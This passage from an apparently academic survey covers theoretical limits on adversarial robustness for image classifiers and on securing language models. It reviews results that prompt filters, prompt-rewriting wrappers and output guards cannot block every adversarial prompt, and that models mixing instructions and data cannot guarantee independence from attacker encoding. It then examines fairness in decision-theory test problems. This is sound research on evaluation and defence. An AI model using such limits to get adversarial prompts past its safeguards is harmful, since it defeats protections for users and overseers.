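The density limit *U*, which can be enormous, determines how far the cube theorem applies to photographs. Suppose a class spreads evenly over a slightly smaller cube, in which each value can take only 99% of its range. In 3,072 dimensions, its density is about 26 trillion, and the theorem implies nothing for ε = 1. If each value can take only half its range, the theorem implies nothing until ε reaches about 18, which means changing a typical value by a third of the scale.

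Photographs are much more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to match. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST's small pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions. They proved that the best possible robustness does not change, once distances are scaled up to match the larger pictures. Higher resolution alone therefore does not make adversarial examples unavoidable. In their experiments, classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of pixels. They suggest this is because the photographs vary more and so are less tightly packed.

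Gilmer and colleagues had already found signs that their bound does not explain failures on real data. They constructed a hypothetical error region containing 1% of MNIST pictures, at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They asked how little a region holding a given share of the pictures can grow when we add everything within ε of it. If every such region grows to cover most pictures, no classifier whose error rate equals that share can be robust. They count an altered picture as a failure only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered picture itself.

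Nobody can search every possible region, so they restricted the search. For ℓ∞ alterations, they grouped similar pictures into clusters, drew a box around each dense cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that, as the numbers of boxes and pictures grow together, the best region of this form approaches the best region of any form. With finite data and an imperfect search, they may miss the best region, so their figures probably overstate the limit that concentration imposes.

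On CIFAR-10, with alterations of up to 8/255, they found a region that held 5.94% of the test pictures and grew to only 18.13%. For a fairer comparison with a real classifier, they looked for a region at least as large as the error rate of a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained in 2018 to resist attack.

| Data and largest ℓ∞ alteration | Region found: share before and after growth | Madry's network: error rate without and with attack |
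|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% |

On MNIST, concentration could account for most of the network's failures under attack. On CIFAR-10, it leaves nearly 24 percentage points unexplained, so Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only cause. The networks are now outdated, but the estimate describes the images rather than the networks. However, even if a suitable region exists, there may be no training method that can produce a classifier whose errors all fall inside it, so part of the gap could come from the difficulty of learning.

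### When data occupy small regions

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) explains what kind of data allows robust classifiers. The paper calls data "concentrated" when most of the probability lies in a tiny volume. This term is easily confused with "concentration of measure", which has almost the opposite implication.

They prove that this kind of packing is necessary for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose the data lie inside a ball of radius 1 and some classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs under ℓ2 alterations of size ε. Then at least one class has all but δ of its probability in a region of volume at most *C* · exp(−*n*ε), where *n* is the number of dimensions and *C* is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the region takes up less than one part in 20 trillion of *C*.

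Packing each class into a small region does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same region. It is sufficient that each class has a region containing all but δ of its probability, and that at most γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier then exists that fails on at most δ + γ of inputs. It assigns each region's label to everything within ε of that region, and γ accounts for the errors caused by overlaps between these expanded regions.

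Their example again uses the sphere, with one class within 0.1 of the north pole and the other spread evenly over the rest. The density of the first class rises without limit towards the pole, so the theorem for the sphere gives no information about that class. A boundary at the edge of the polar cap classifies every point correctly, and an attack of size 0.01 can reach only a tenth of the polar class. In high dimensions, a boundary halfway to the equator would be much more robust, since almost all of the other class lies near the equator.

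This result fits the evidence that people recognise slightly altered photographs with little trouble. Pal and colleagues infer that natural pictures are probably packed in this way. But their classifier is theoretical, like the region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found, and the general theorem doesn't show how to train it from examples.

### Limits for language models

Claims that no one can fully secure a language model differ greatly in which models and defences they cover. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), an early example, proves within its own mathematical model that if a language model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, and that longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it would therefore not protect the model against an adversary who chooses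 the prompt.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that inspect prompts. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. A developer therefore cannot promise that a fast filter will secure every model it might be used with. The result does not show that filtering fails for any particular commercial model, and Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proof behave in contrived ways.

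Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, goes further and concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. But the statements Vassilev shows to be unprovable have the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than a certain length", and a guard can block a prompt without proving any such statement. A guard that blocks every prompt is useless, but no prompt evades it, so the conclusion can't hold for all guards.

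Other results avoid this problem by requiring the defence to be useful. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged and must be continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose each prompt has a harm score that varies continuously, and a series of safe prompts approaches a prompt exactly on the safety threshold. The wrapper leaves each safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the threshold prompt unchanged.

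The proof is correct, and Bhatt and colleagues verified it with the proof checker Lean. But a prompt exactly on the threshold may do little harm if the designer has set the threshold cautiously. Showing that clearly unsafe prompts also survive requires assuming that harm rises steeply past the threshold compared with how fast the wrapper can reduce it. A filter that refuses suspicious prompts outright isn't continuous, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover training or filters on the model's output.

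Some models process trusted instructions and untrusted text in one shared network. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that nothing inside such a network can guarantee that its decisions to refuse a request or use a tool never depend on how an attacker encodes the text. Their argument does not cover a separate program that decides which tools the model may use.

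The most exact of these limits applies to guards that inspect a model's output. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assume that a model can produce any finite string, and prove that a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can always work out whether an output violates it, as with a ban on listed phrases. No program can do this for a ban on programs that would ever delete a file when run, so every guard for that policy makes infinitely many mistakes.

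A guard can misclassify infinitely many outputs and still rarely make a mistake. Amer and colleagues show that, for any probability distribution over outputs, some guard blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many to classify, so a perfect guard exists in principle, although building it may be impractical. A runtime monitor can also enforce the ban exactly if it has access to every action and can stop a deletion before it happens.

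### Impossible tests and difficult tests

If a model can produce any string, no guard can enforce an undecidable policy perfectly, so a test that requires perfection cannot rank guards. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing that requirement with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Guards can then be compared by their error rates under those conditions.

For classifiers, whether a demand is impossible depends on the size of the alteration. If a class satisfies Dohmatob's condition with σ = 1, every classifier with a 1% error rate has a robust accuracy of at most 1% at size 6.07, so a test at that size can barely distinguish them. At size 3 the theorem sets no ceiling, and large differences are possible. An evaluator should therefore test at several sizes, including some small enough for a good system to pass, and report the ordinary error rate, because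 a more accurate classifier has a higher ceiling.

The networks of 2018 failed on both the spheres task and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but simple rules solve the spheres task, and none of these theorems shows that every classifier must fail the CIFAR-10 test. The 2019 measurements suggest that concentration leaves considerable room for improvement on CIFAR-10. A developer therefore cannot blame a network's failure on this test on high-dimensional geometry alone, and the test remains a reasonable way to compare networks.

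## Problems that reward behaviour and ignore the algorithm

The theorems about adversarial examples can show that a test is too hard for every system, but not that someone has rigged it against a particular one. Decision theorists have thought hard about rigging, because a theory's defenders can excuse any loss by calling the problem unfair. They usually call a problem fair if it rewards agents for what they do, regardless of how they decided to do it. Much of this work appeared on the web forum LessWrong and its offshoots, some of it under pseudonyms.

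### Paying for choices, not reasons

Yudkowsky, in *Fair problem class*, gives the example of someone who pays an agent $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y. This is fair because the payment doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. Paying only agents that chose X because of its place in the alphabet would be unfair. Fair payoffs may also depend on the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in each situation it might face.

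Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower, informal definition. The outcome must depend only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and the agent's beliefs must be accurate. Without the condition on beliefs, an experimenter could lie about which of two buttons pays, and careful reasoners would do worse than people who press at random.

The table applies this definition to five versions of Newcomb's problem.

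| The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if | Fair? | What she responds to |
|---|---|---|
| she predicts that the agent will take only B | Yes | The choice |
| a brain scan shows that the agent does not follow causal decision theory | No | The agent's theory |
| she predicts that the agent will take only B, and will not decide by tossing a coin | No | The method of choosing |
| she predicts that the agent will endorse taking only B, whatever it then does | No | The agent's opinion |
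| she predicts that the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem | No | Behaviour in another dilemma |

In the fair version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor may still need a brain scan, which is acceptable as long as she uses it only to predict the choice. Anyone who predictably takes one box will then very probably find the million there, even if they do it out of superstition. Nozick's original version was slightly unfair by this definition, because the predictor left the box empty if she expected someone to decide by tossing a coin.

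The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that their definition of a fair problem is tailored to their own theory. The word "depends" in the definition is open to other readings. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends partly on what is already in box B, which the agent cannot control. An evidential decision theorist can count any correlation between choice and payoff as dependence, and evidential decision theory will often do best by that standard.

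Schwarz is right that the definition is not neutral. Causal decision theory does at least as well as any rival on problems that respond only to actions the agent has already taken. Newcomb's problem falls outside that class because the predictor responds to a choice the agent has yet to make. Both that class and the wider one that includes Newcomb's problem ignore the agent's algorithm, so the principle that only behaviour should count does not determine which class is fair.

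### Same action, same outcome

The researcher Benja Fallenstein proposed a formal definition that avoids the word "depends". A decision problem is a program with a slot for an agent, and the agent is also a program. Write *P*(*A*) for the outcome when agent *A* faces problem *P*. The problem is extensional if, for any two agents *A* and *B*,

if A and B take the same action, then P(A) = P(B).

An extensional problem has a fixed table with one outcome for each action. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the table lists $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. If the predictor makes random mistakes 1% of the time, each action has a fixed lottery instead of a fixed sum. But if the predictor's error rate depends on the kind of reasoner, two agents who make the same choice can have different prospects, and the problem is no longer extensional.

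Past results cannot prove that a problem's outcome depends only on the choice made. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. People with a certain gene would be ill for only a day after vaccine B, but by coincidence none of them has taken it, so it looks as though only the choice of vaccine matters. An investigator has to know how the vaccines work to discover that the gene matters too.

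The image classifier's worst-case risk depends only on which answer it gives to each picture, so two networks that give the same answers to all pictures have the same risk. Their measured scores can still differ if the attack uses the networks' internals and one network's internals make its errors easier to find.

### Evil problems

An extensional problem can still be rigged. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone described how to do this for any decision theory, and Fallenstein turned the description into a proof. The construction starts with any theory *T* and a choice between a red button and a green one.

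1. A program works out which button *T* would press in this very problem.
2. The agent under test, which may or may not follow *T*, presses a button.
3. The program pays $1 if the agent pressed the same button as *T*, and $2 if it pressed the other one.

Suppose an agent that follows theory *T* would press red. We then set red to pay $1 and green to pay $2, regardless of who presses them or why, so the problem is extensional. The agent that follows *T* gets $1, while a simple agent that always presses green gets $2. This is an "evil" problem for *T*, and we can construct one for every other theory in the same way. The construction resembles Putnam's method of building a sequence from a predictor's own forecasts.

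The recipe looks circular, because the program has to work out what *T* does in a problem that already refers to *T*. Fallenstein avoids an endless loop by letting *T* check whether a statement about the problem has a proof, but not run the problem. With this restriction, a theorem of provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, guarantees that *T* has exactly one consistent answer.

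To see why *T* does not press green, suppose it works by looking for proofs that an action leads to a good outcome. It can prove that the program's calculation will match its own choice, and therefore that it will get $1 whichever button it presses. It then presses the first button on its list, which is red. To prove that green would pay $2, it would have to prove that it will press red. But if it found such a proof, it would press green, and the proof would be wrong.

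The difference in payoffs can be large. drnickbone's examples targeted timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. In one, the predictor simulates a follower of that theory in Newcomb's problem, fills box B if the simulated agent takes only B, and then offers the same boxes to everyone. A real follower of the theory reasons that its choice will match the simulated agent's, takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that box B is full, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The reasoning is the same if box A holds nearly $1,000,000, and the others then get almost twice as much as the follower.

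Another example has ten boxes, of which the agent may take only one. The predictor works out how likely a follower of timeless decision theory is to choose each box, and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The follower's best plan is to choose each box with equal probability, which wins a tenth of the time. Any other agent can work out that the million is then in box 1. With more boxes, the follower's chances are even worse.

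Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a game of this kind in a footnote. They call an agent that follows functional decision theory Fiona and one that follows causal decision theory Carl. If someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, Fiona always loses, and Carl may win. They suggest that the proper comparison for Fiona's result is Carl's result in a game called "act differently from Carl". But they admit they know no principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

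The conversion is easy in this case, but the resulting test is useless for ranking agents that do not act at random, because they all lose when each has to act differently from a copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a theory that matches or beats every rival on fair problems, and they say they have found no intuitively fair problem on which functional decision theory loses. If "fair" only means extensional, no theory can match or beat every rival on all fair problems. Since every theory has an evil problem, finding one for a particular theory is no reason to abandon it.

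### What enough true axioms can guarantee

Fallenstein also proved a positive result about updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of functional decision theory. In a version by Vladimir Slepnev, UDT starts with the best possible outcome and searches for a proof that one of its actions would lead to it. If it finds a proof, it takes that action. Otherwise it moves on to the next-best outcome, and so on. If it never finds a proof, it takes a default action. No real program could fully carry out this procedure, because it requires determining when no proof exists.

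A problem is provably extensional if provability logic can prove that it is extensional. Fallenstein showed that for every such problem there is a true statement φ such that UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get once φ is among its axioms. This statement can be the table of outcomes, for example "red pays $1 and green pays $2". UDT can then prove that pressing green leads to $2, so it presses green. Its search cannot end earlier with a proof that some action pays $3, because UDT would then take that action and, since its axioms are true, receive $3, which no action pays.

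This is consistent with the existence of evil problems because the axiom in Fallenstein's theorem is chosen after the problem. Each provably extensional problem has an axiom that solves it, but no single axiom solves them all. Adding an axiom to UDT gives a different theory, and drnickbone's recipe produces a new evil problem for it.

The theorem establishes that UDT can use the relevant facts if it has them. This isn't true of every theory, since a causal decision theorist can know the whole table for Newcomb's problem and still take both boxes. But the theorem may not show much about UDT's ability, because φ gives UDT the answer.

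Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* contains Fallenstein's proof. On a provably extensional problem, UDT does at least as well as any rival whose action and outcome can be proved from UDT's axioms, provided those axioms are true. For example, suppose UDT can prove that the rival presses green and gets $2. Because the problem is provably extensional, UDT can also prove that it would get $2 by pressing green itself. It will therefore press green unless it has already found a proof that some action pays at least as much.

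Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff worked out that the tailor-made axioms are unnecessary. In the notation of provability logic, □*X* means that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove *X*, and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. So □⊥ means that the axioms are inconsistent, □□⊥ means that they prove their own inconsistency, and so on. For any given problem and rival, UDT needs only one extra axiom, the negation of a long enough statement of this form. The required length depends on the problem and the rival, so for any fixed length there is still an evil problem.

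This resembles the guarantee Ebtekar and colleagues offer for learning, that no accessible rival can do much better. It also suggests a defence of theories that fail on evil problems. The rival that presses green does better because the designer built the problem around a calculation that *T* could not complete. If *T* were given the answer in a usable form, a theory like UDT would do equally well. For the person relying on the agent, though, a loss caused by missing information is as bad as any other.

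### When the environment can only predict the agent

The problems in Fallenstein's theorems run the agent and respond to what it does. A predictor who acts first usually has to reason about the agent instead of running it. Patrick LaVictoire, who posts as orthonormal, showed that UDT's guarantee does not extend to these cases, and that no theory of this type can replace it.

LaVictoire's example consists of two problems with the same two actions, left and right. An agent wins the Left problem if and only if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that it goes left, and wins the Right problem if and only if they prove that it goes right. Each problem is trivial by itself, since an agent can win the first by always going left and the second by always going right. A good theory ought to win both, but LaVictoire proved that no theory in Fallenstein's framework can.

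The proof depends on these theories making decisions only by checking which statements have proofs. An inconsistent system proves every statement. If arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement the theory checks would therefore have a proof in both problems, and the theory would act the same way in both. Arithmetic can prove that this would happen if it were inconsistent. If it could also prove that the theory goes left in the Left problem and right in the Right problem, it could conclude that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

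A theory might still go left in the Left problem and right in the Right problem. But in at least one of them, arithmetic could not prove that it would, so it would lose despite taking the correct action. An agent that always takes that action would win. The problem is therefore not extensional, because two agents that do the same thing get different outcomes.

Yudkowsky and Soares call Newcomb's problem fair to anyone who takes one box "predictably", but whether an agent is predictable can depend on its algorithm. A predictor who responds only to her own predictions may therefore treat two agents differently even though they make the same choice.

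### A predictor weaker than the agent

Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor shows how such a problem can penalise intelligence. It is Newcomb's problem with an agent that has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent simulates her to find out whether she has filled box B, then regards the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but she can foresee that it will reason this way, so she leaves box B empty. An agent too weak to simulate her might have taken only box B and received the million.

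*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs, using either Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) or ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory). ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

| Version | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
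|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 |

When the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will, and therefore that taking one box pays $1,000,000. When the agent has only the weaker axioms but can search without limit, it can reproduce the predictor's whole search. If the predictor has filled box B, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and if she has not, it proves that taking both pays $1,000. It takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove this in advance because she has stronger axioms.

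One defence of the losing agent is that its axioms cannot prove the predictor's system consistent, so it has no grounds for trusting her. Even so, its reasoning is peculiar, because it proves that it would get nothing by taking one box and cannot prove that it would get a million.

People disagree about whether Agent Simulates Predictor is fair. Chris Leong, who raised the question on LessWrong, leaned towards calling it unfair because the predictor can analyse only agents below a certain complexity. In a variant that makes this limit explicit, the predictor runs the agent for *N* steps and, if the agent has not finished, assumes that it will take both boxes. An agent that decides at step *N* + 1 to take one box therefore finds that box empty.

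We could make the variant fair by counting the time an agent takes as part of its behaviour, since any two agents that make the same choice in the same time would then get the same outcome. This is reasonable because an evaluator can observe speed and an agent can often control it. An agent can be designed to monitor its running time and win if *N* is large but has a short description, such as a tower of powers of 3. But an agent that searches through proofs in order will be too slow if *N* is a large random number, because any proof about the problem has to include *N*. Writing *N* down takes about log₂ *N* bits, and there are at least *N* strings of that length to search.

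Repetition can also make the original problem fair. Suppose the same kind of agent meets the same kind of predictor many times, and the predictor learns from the record. It will eventually predict any agent with a stable policy, however complicated the agent's code, so only the policy will matter in the long run. This defence does not apply to an agent that meets the predictor only once.

### Opponents who pass on a prejudice

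Other agents in a problem can also treat an agent unfairly, even if each of them responds only to behaviour. LaVictoire's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can reason about each other's code. Each program chooses to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

A problem can respond only to an agent's behaviour and still penalise it for a trait such as eye colour. BlueEyedBot, a program that considers cooperating only with blue-eyed agents, is plainly unfair. MetaBlueEyedBot never checks eye colour and considers cooperating only with agents that predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot. A sensible brown-eyed agent will defect against BlueEyedBot, which would defect against it anyway, so MetaBlueEyedBot will refuse to cooperate with that agent.

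The definition by Yudkowsky and Soares excludes MetaBlueEyedBot, because that bot responds to an agent's behaviour in a different dilemma. But it also excludes PrudentBot for the same reason, and LaVictoire wants to count PrudentBot as fair. PrudentBot cooperates with an agent if it can prove that the agent will cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against a program that always defects. Because of the second condition, PrudentBot defects against agents that cooperate with everyone, which it can safely exploit. Similarly, people often decide whether to trust someone partly by how that person treats others.

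LaVictoire's tentative solution is to define fairness for agents and problems together. A fair agent bases its choice only on how likely it thinks fair agents are to take various actions in fair environments. In a fair problem, the payoffs depend only on everyone's actions, and all the other agents are fair. MetaBlueEyedBot is then unfair because it bases its choice on behaviour towards an unfair agent.

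This definition is circular, since it uses fair agents to define fair agents. LaVictoire suggests ranking the agents and letting each one consider only those of lower rank, but worries that this would exclude some interesting agents. An agent could also evade the definition by hiding its prejudice in its probability estimates, for example by assuming that people with brown eyes are likely to defect. LaVictoire is unsure whether the definition excludes every version of the eye-colour problem. An evaluator would face the same difficulty when auditing a chain of automated decisions, where one system can pass on an earlier system's bias about a characteristic without using that characteristic itself.

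### Choosing by likely problems

Wei Dai, who helped develop updateless decision theory, questions whether defining a fair class is useful at all. Dai sees no reason to exclude Agent Simulates Predictor, because it captures something about real bargaining and does not seem impossible to solve. Dai would rather look for a decision theory that makes the best trade-offs over the problems that people and their AI systems will actually face.

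Bargaining can produce something like an evil problem without a malicious designer. In a game described in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least 1. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise they get nothing. One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it, which counts as naming $9 every time. Any agent *X* can be matched against this rock.

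- If *X* always names $1, the rock gets $9. Now let *X* play against a copy of itself. By symmetry it averages at most $5, but the rock would have got $9 in its place.
- If *X* sometimes names more than $1, it sometimes gets nothing, so it averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it would have done better.

Every agent therefore has some opponent against which a rock would do better. One reply is that playing against *X* is unfair if *X* gives in to real rocks but not to agents that make themselves behave like rocks. The post answers that meeting a copy of oneself is a reasonable problem, and that if the definition excludes that problem because of how *X* behaves, *X* is not a fair agent either. The reply also does not help an agent that refuses to give in to the $9 rock, because a rock ignores its opponent's algorithm.

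Leong replied to Dai that the real world can be unfair and agents have to cope with that, but that this does not make every real problem a fair test. Leong added that defining fair classes has been productive, since one class led to causal decision theory and another to timeless decision theory. Leong also suspected that any theory that does well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor will do badly on others. Dai answered that a combined theory could identify the kind of problem and then apply the theory that suits it. This would work wherever the agent can tell the problems apart, but the combined theory would still have an evil problem of its own.

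Dai's approach suits someone who has to choose an agent for a particular job. If the agent will often deal with weaker predictors, being easy to predict is an advantage, and a test that ignored it would be misleading. People also respond to more than behaviour, and many would treat two machines that acted alike differently if they believed only one was conscious. But Dai's approach requires an estimate of how often each kind of problem will arise, and two evaluators with different estimates can rank the same agents differently. Checking whether a test gives the same score for the same behaviour requires no such estimate.

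## Comparing two systems when the test responds to each

A test can apply the same rule to every agent and still give some of them a harder task. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box for nearly every one-boxer and leaves it empty for nearly every two-boxer. A one-boxer who leaves with more money may have chosen better or may have been given a better box. Comparing two AI systems raises the same doubt when the evaluator has built the test around one system's mistakes.

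### Riches and opportunities

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They argue that because anyone can foresee the gap in winnings, it is evidence that one-boxing is rational.

David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because their box was already empty when they chose. He borrowed from Allan Gibbard and William Harper the moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, compares the one-boxers' argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe the reply as a dispute about reference classes. Among people whose boxes hold the same amount, two-boxers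 always do better.

Lewis did not think this settled the matter. He tried to construct the opposite case, in which a predictor leaves a million for anyone she expects to make the choice that is irrational by evidential decision theory. No such predictor is possible, because once she has convincingly announced her policy, making that choice is excellent evidence of a million, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

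The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, denies that two-boxers always lack the opportunity. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019), he imagines a machine on which button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. A chip in Jones's brain looks for a pattern that always occurs before someone decides to press M. If the chip detects it, an operator reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, because he could have pressed M and could not have done so without getting it.

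The argument is aimed at people who already accept that a bystander can remove someone's opportunities just by standing ready to intervene. They may still object that Jones could not have pressed M, because the necessary pattern never appeared in his brain. Ahmed considers and rejects this objection.

### Equal opportunity

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), accepts the two-boxers' reply but thinks wealth can sometimes be evidence of rationality. His example of a misleading comparison is Bluecomb, which has the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, except that an observer fills the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes, takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Green has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer but chose badly, because taking both boxes would have given Blue another $1,000.

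In Coin Toss, by contrast, the richer agent is the one who chose well. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. Agents can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson always takes it for free and gains $1,000 a round on average, while Dudley always pays and loses $2,000. The odds are the same for both, so only their decisions can explain the gap.

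Wells argues that comparing agents' wealth supports a conclusion about their rationality only if they had an equal opportunity to succeed. Their results must not reflect systematic differences in circumstances outside their control. He argues that Newcomb's problem fails this condition, just as Bluecomb does. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, she is rewarding people for a property of their brains.

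However, people know their own eye colour but not what the scan found. Schwarz reports Ahmed's view that two agents face the same choice only if they have the same information. By that standard, Blue and Green face different choices, while a one-boxer and a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem face the same one. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, because someone who already knows her eye colour gains no evidence about it by choosing one box.

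### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells then looks for a problem that gives everyone an equal opportunity but on which the two theories disagree. His answer adds a predictor and a light to Coin Toss:

1. A fair coin determines whether the box contains the cheque or the invoice.
2. The predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay $3,000 for the box. She turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns it off if the box contains the invoice and she expects the agent to buy. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set the light.
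3. The agent can look at the light for nothing, or pay a $2,000 fee to decide without looking.
4. The agent buys the box or takes it for free.

Suppose the predictor is always right. The table shows the average result for agents who look at the light.

| Light | Agents who buy the box | Agents who take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | +$3,000 (a quarter of the time) | +$2,667 (three quarters of the time) |
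| Off | −$3,667 (three quarters of the time) | −$4,000 (a quarter of the time) |
| Overall | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

Buyers do better than agents who take the box for free, both when the light is on and when it is off, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because buyers see the light off three times as often as on, while the other agents see the opposite.

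Once the agent has seen the light, evidential decision theory recommends buying whether the light is on or off, because buying is then better news about what the box contains. Wells calculates that buying is still about $200 better when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Causal decision theory recommends taking the box for free, because buying cannot change its contents.

Wells calls his evidentialist Eva and his causalist Casey. Before looking, Eva foresees that looking will lead her to buy, and that buyers lose $2,000 on average. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so she pays. Casey looks and takes the box, both for free, and gains $1,000. In reply to the one-boxers' taunt, Wells blames Eva's losses on her theory, because the coin has given both of them the cheque equally often.

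Eva could avoid the loss if she could commit herself in advance to look at the light and then take the box for free, so some philosophers blame her inability to bind herself, not her theory. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so that doesn't explain why Eva does worse. But Eva's problem may be common among decision theories. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge of inconsistency over time, given the assumptions about belief that such charges rely on.

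### Ahmed's reply

Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) on three grounds:

- Wells has not described a decision problem in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists despite having the same opportunities.
- His example can be turned into four possible decision problems, and evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, although they typically have better opportunities.
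- In another case, causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up worse off.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains the objection to Wells's comparison. When Eva and Casey decide whether to pay the fee, Eva knows she will later follow evidential decision theory, and Casey knows she will later follow causal decision theory. They have different evidence relevant to the decision, so the comparison is not like for like. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the two do not face the same problem.

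The two theories agree about the fee whenever the agents have the same expectations. If Casey expected to buy the box after looking, then under causal decision theory she should pay the fee too, because an average loss of $1,000 is better than one of $2,000. If Eva expected to take the box for free after looking, then under evidential decision theory she should not pay it. The theories disagree only after the agent has seen the light, and among agents who have seen the same thing, the buyers do better.

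But Eva and Casey expect different things because they follow different theories, and both expectations are correct. A sponsor who keeps an agent's winnings would do better to send Casey to this problem, however we classify it, and Eva to Newcomb's problem. Ahmed's second ground is also weaker against Wells than it seems, because someone who insists on equal opportunity will not be impressed that evidentialists do well when they have better opportunities.

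Weatherson objects that Ahmed's standard would also disqualify the original argument for one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist expects an empty box and the evidentialist expects a full one, so their beliefs differ too. Weatherson adds an example designed to avoid Ahmed's complaint. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon, who has predicted the player's plan but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The table shows the player's payoffs.

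| Coin | Player says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Every sensible player says "up" on heads. On tails, an evidentialist says "down", because the demon will have predicted this and will guess tails, which pays 44. If she planned to say "up" on tails as well, the demon would have no information and would guess at random, and she would average 34 on tails. But her plan also lets the demon tell when the coin has landed heads, and she then gets only 40, so she averages 42 over both outcomes. One version of causal decision theory developed by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow recommends always saying "up", which averages 127 over both outcomes.

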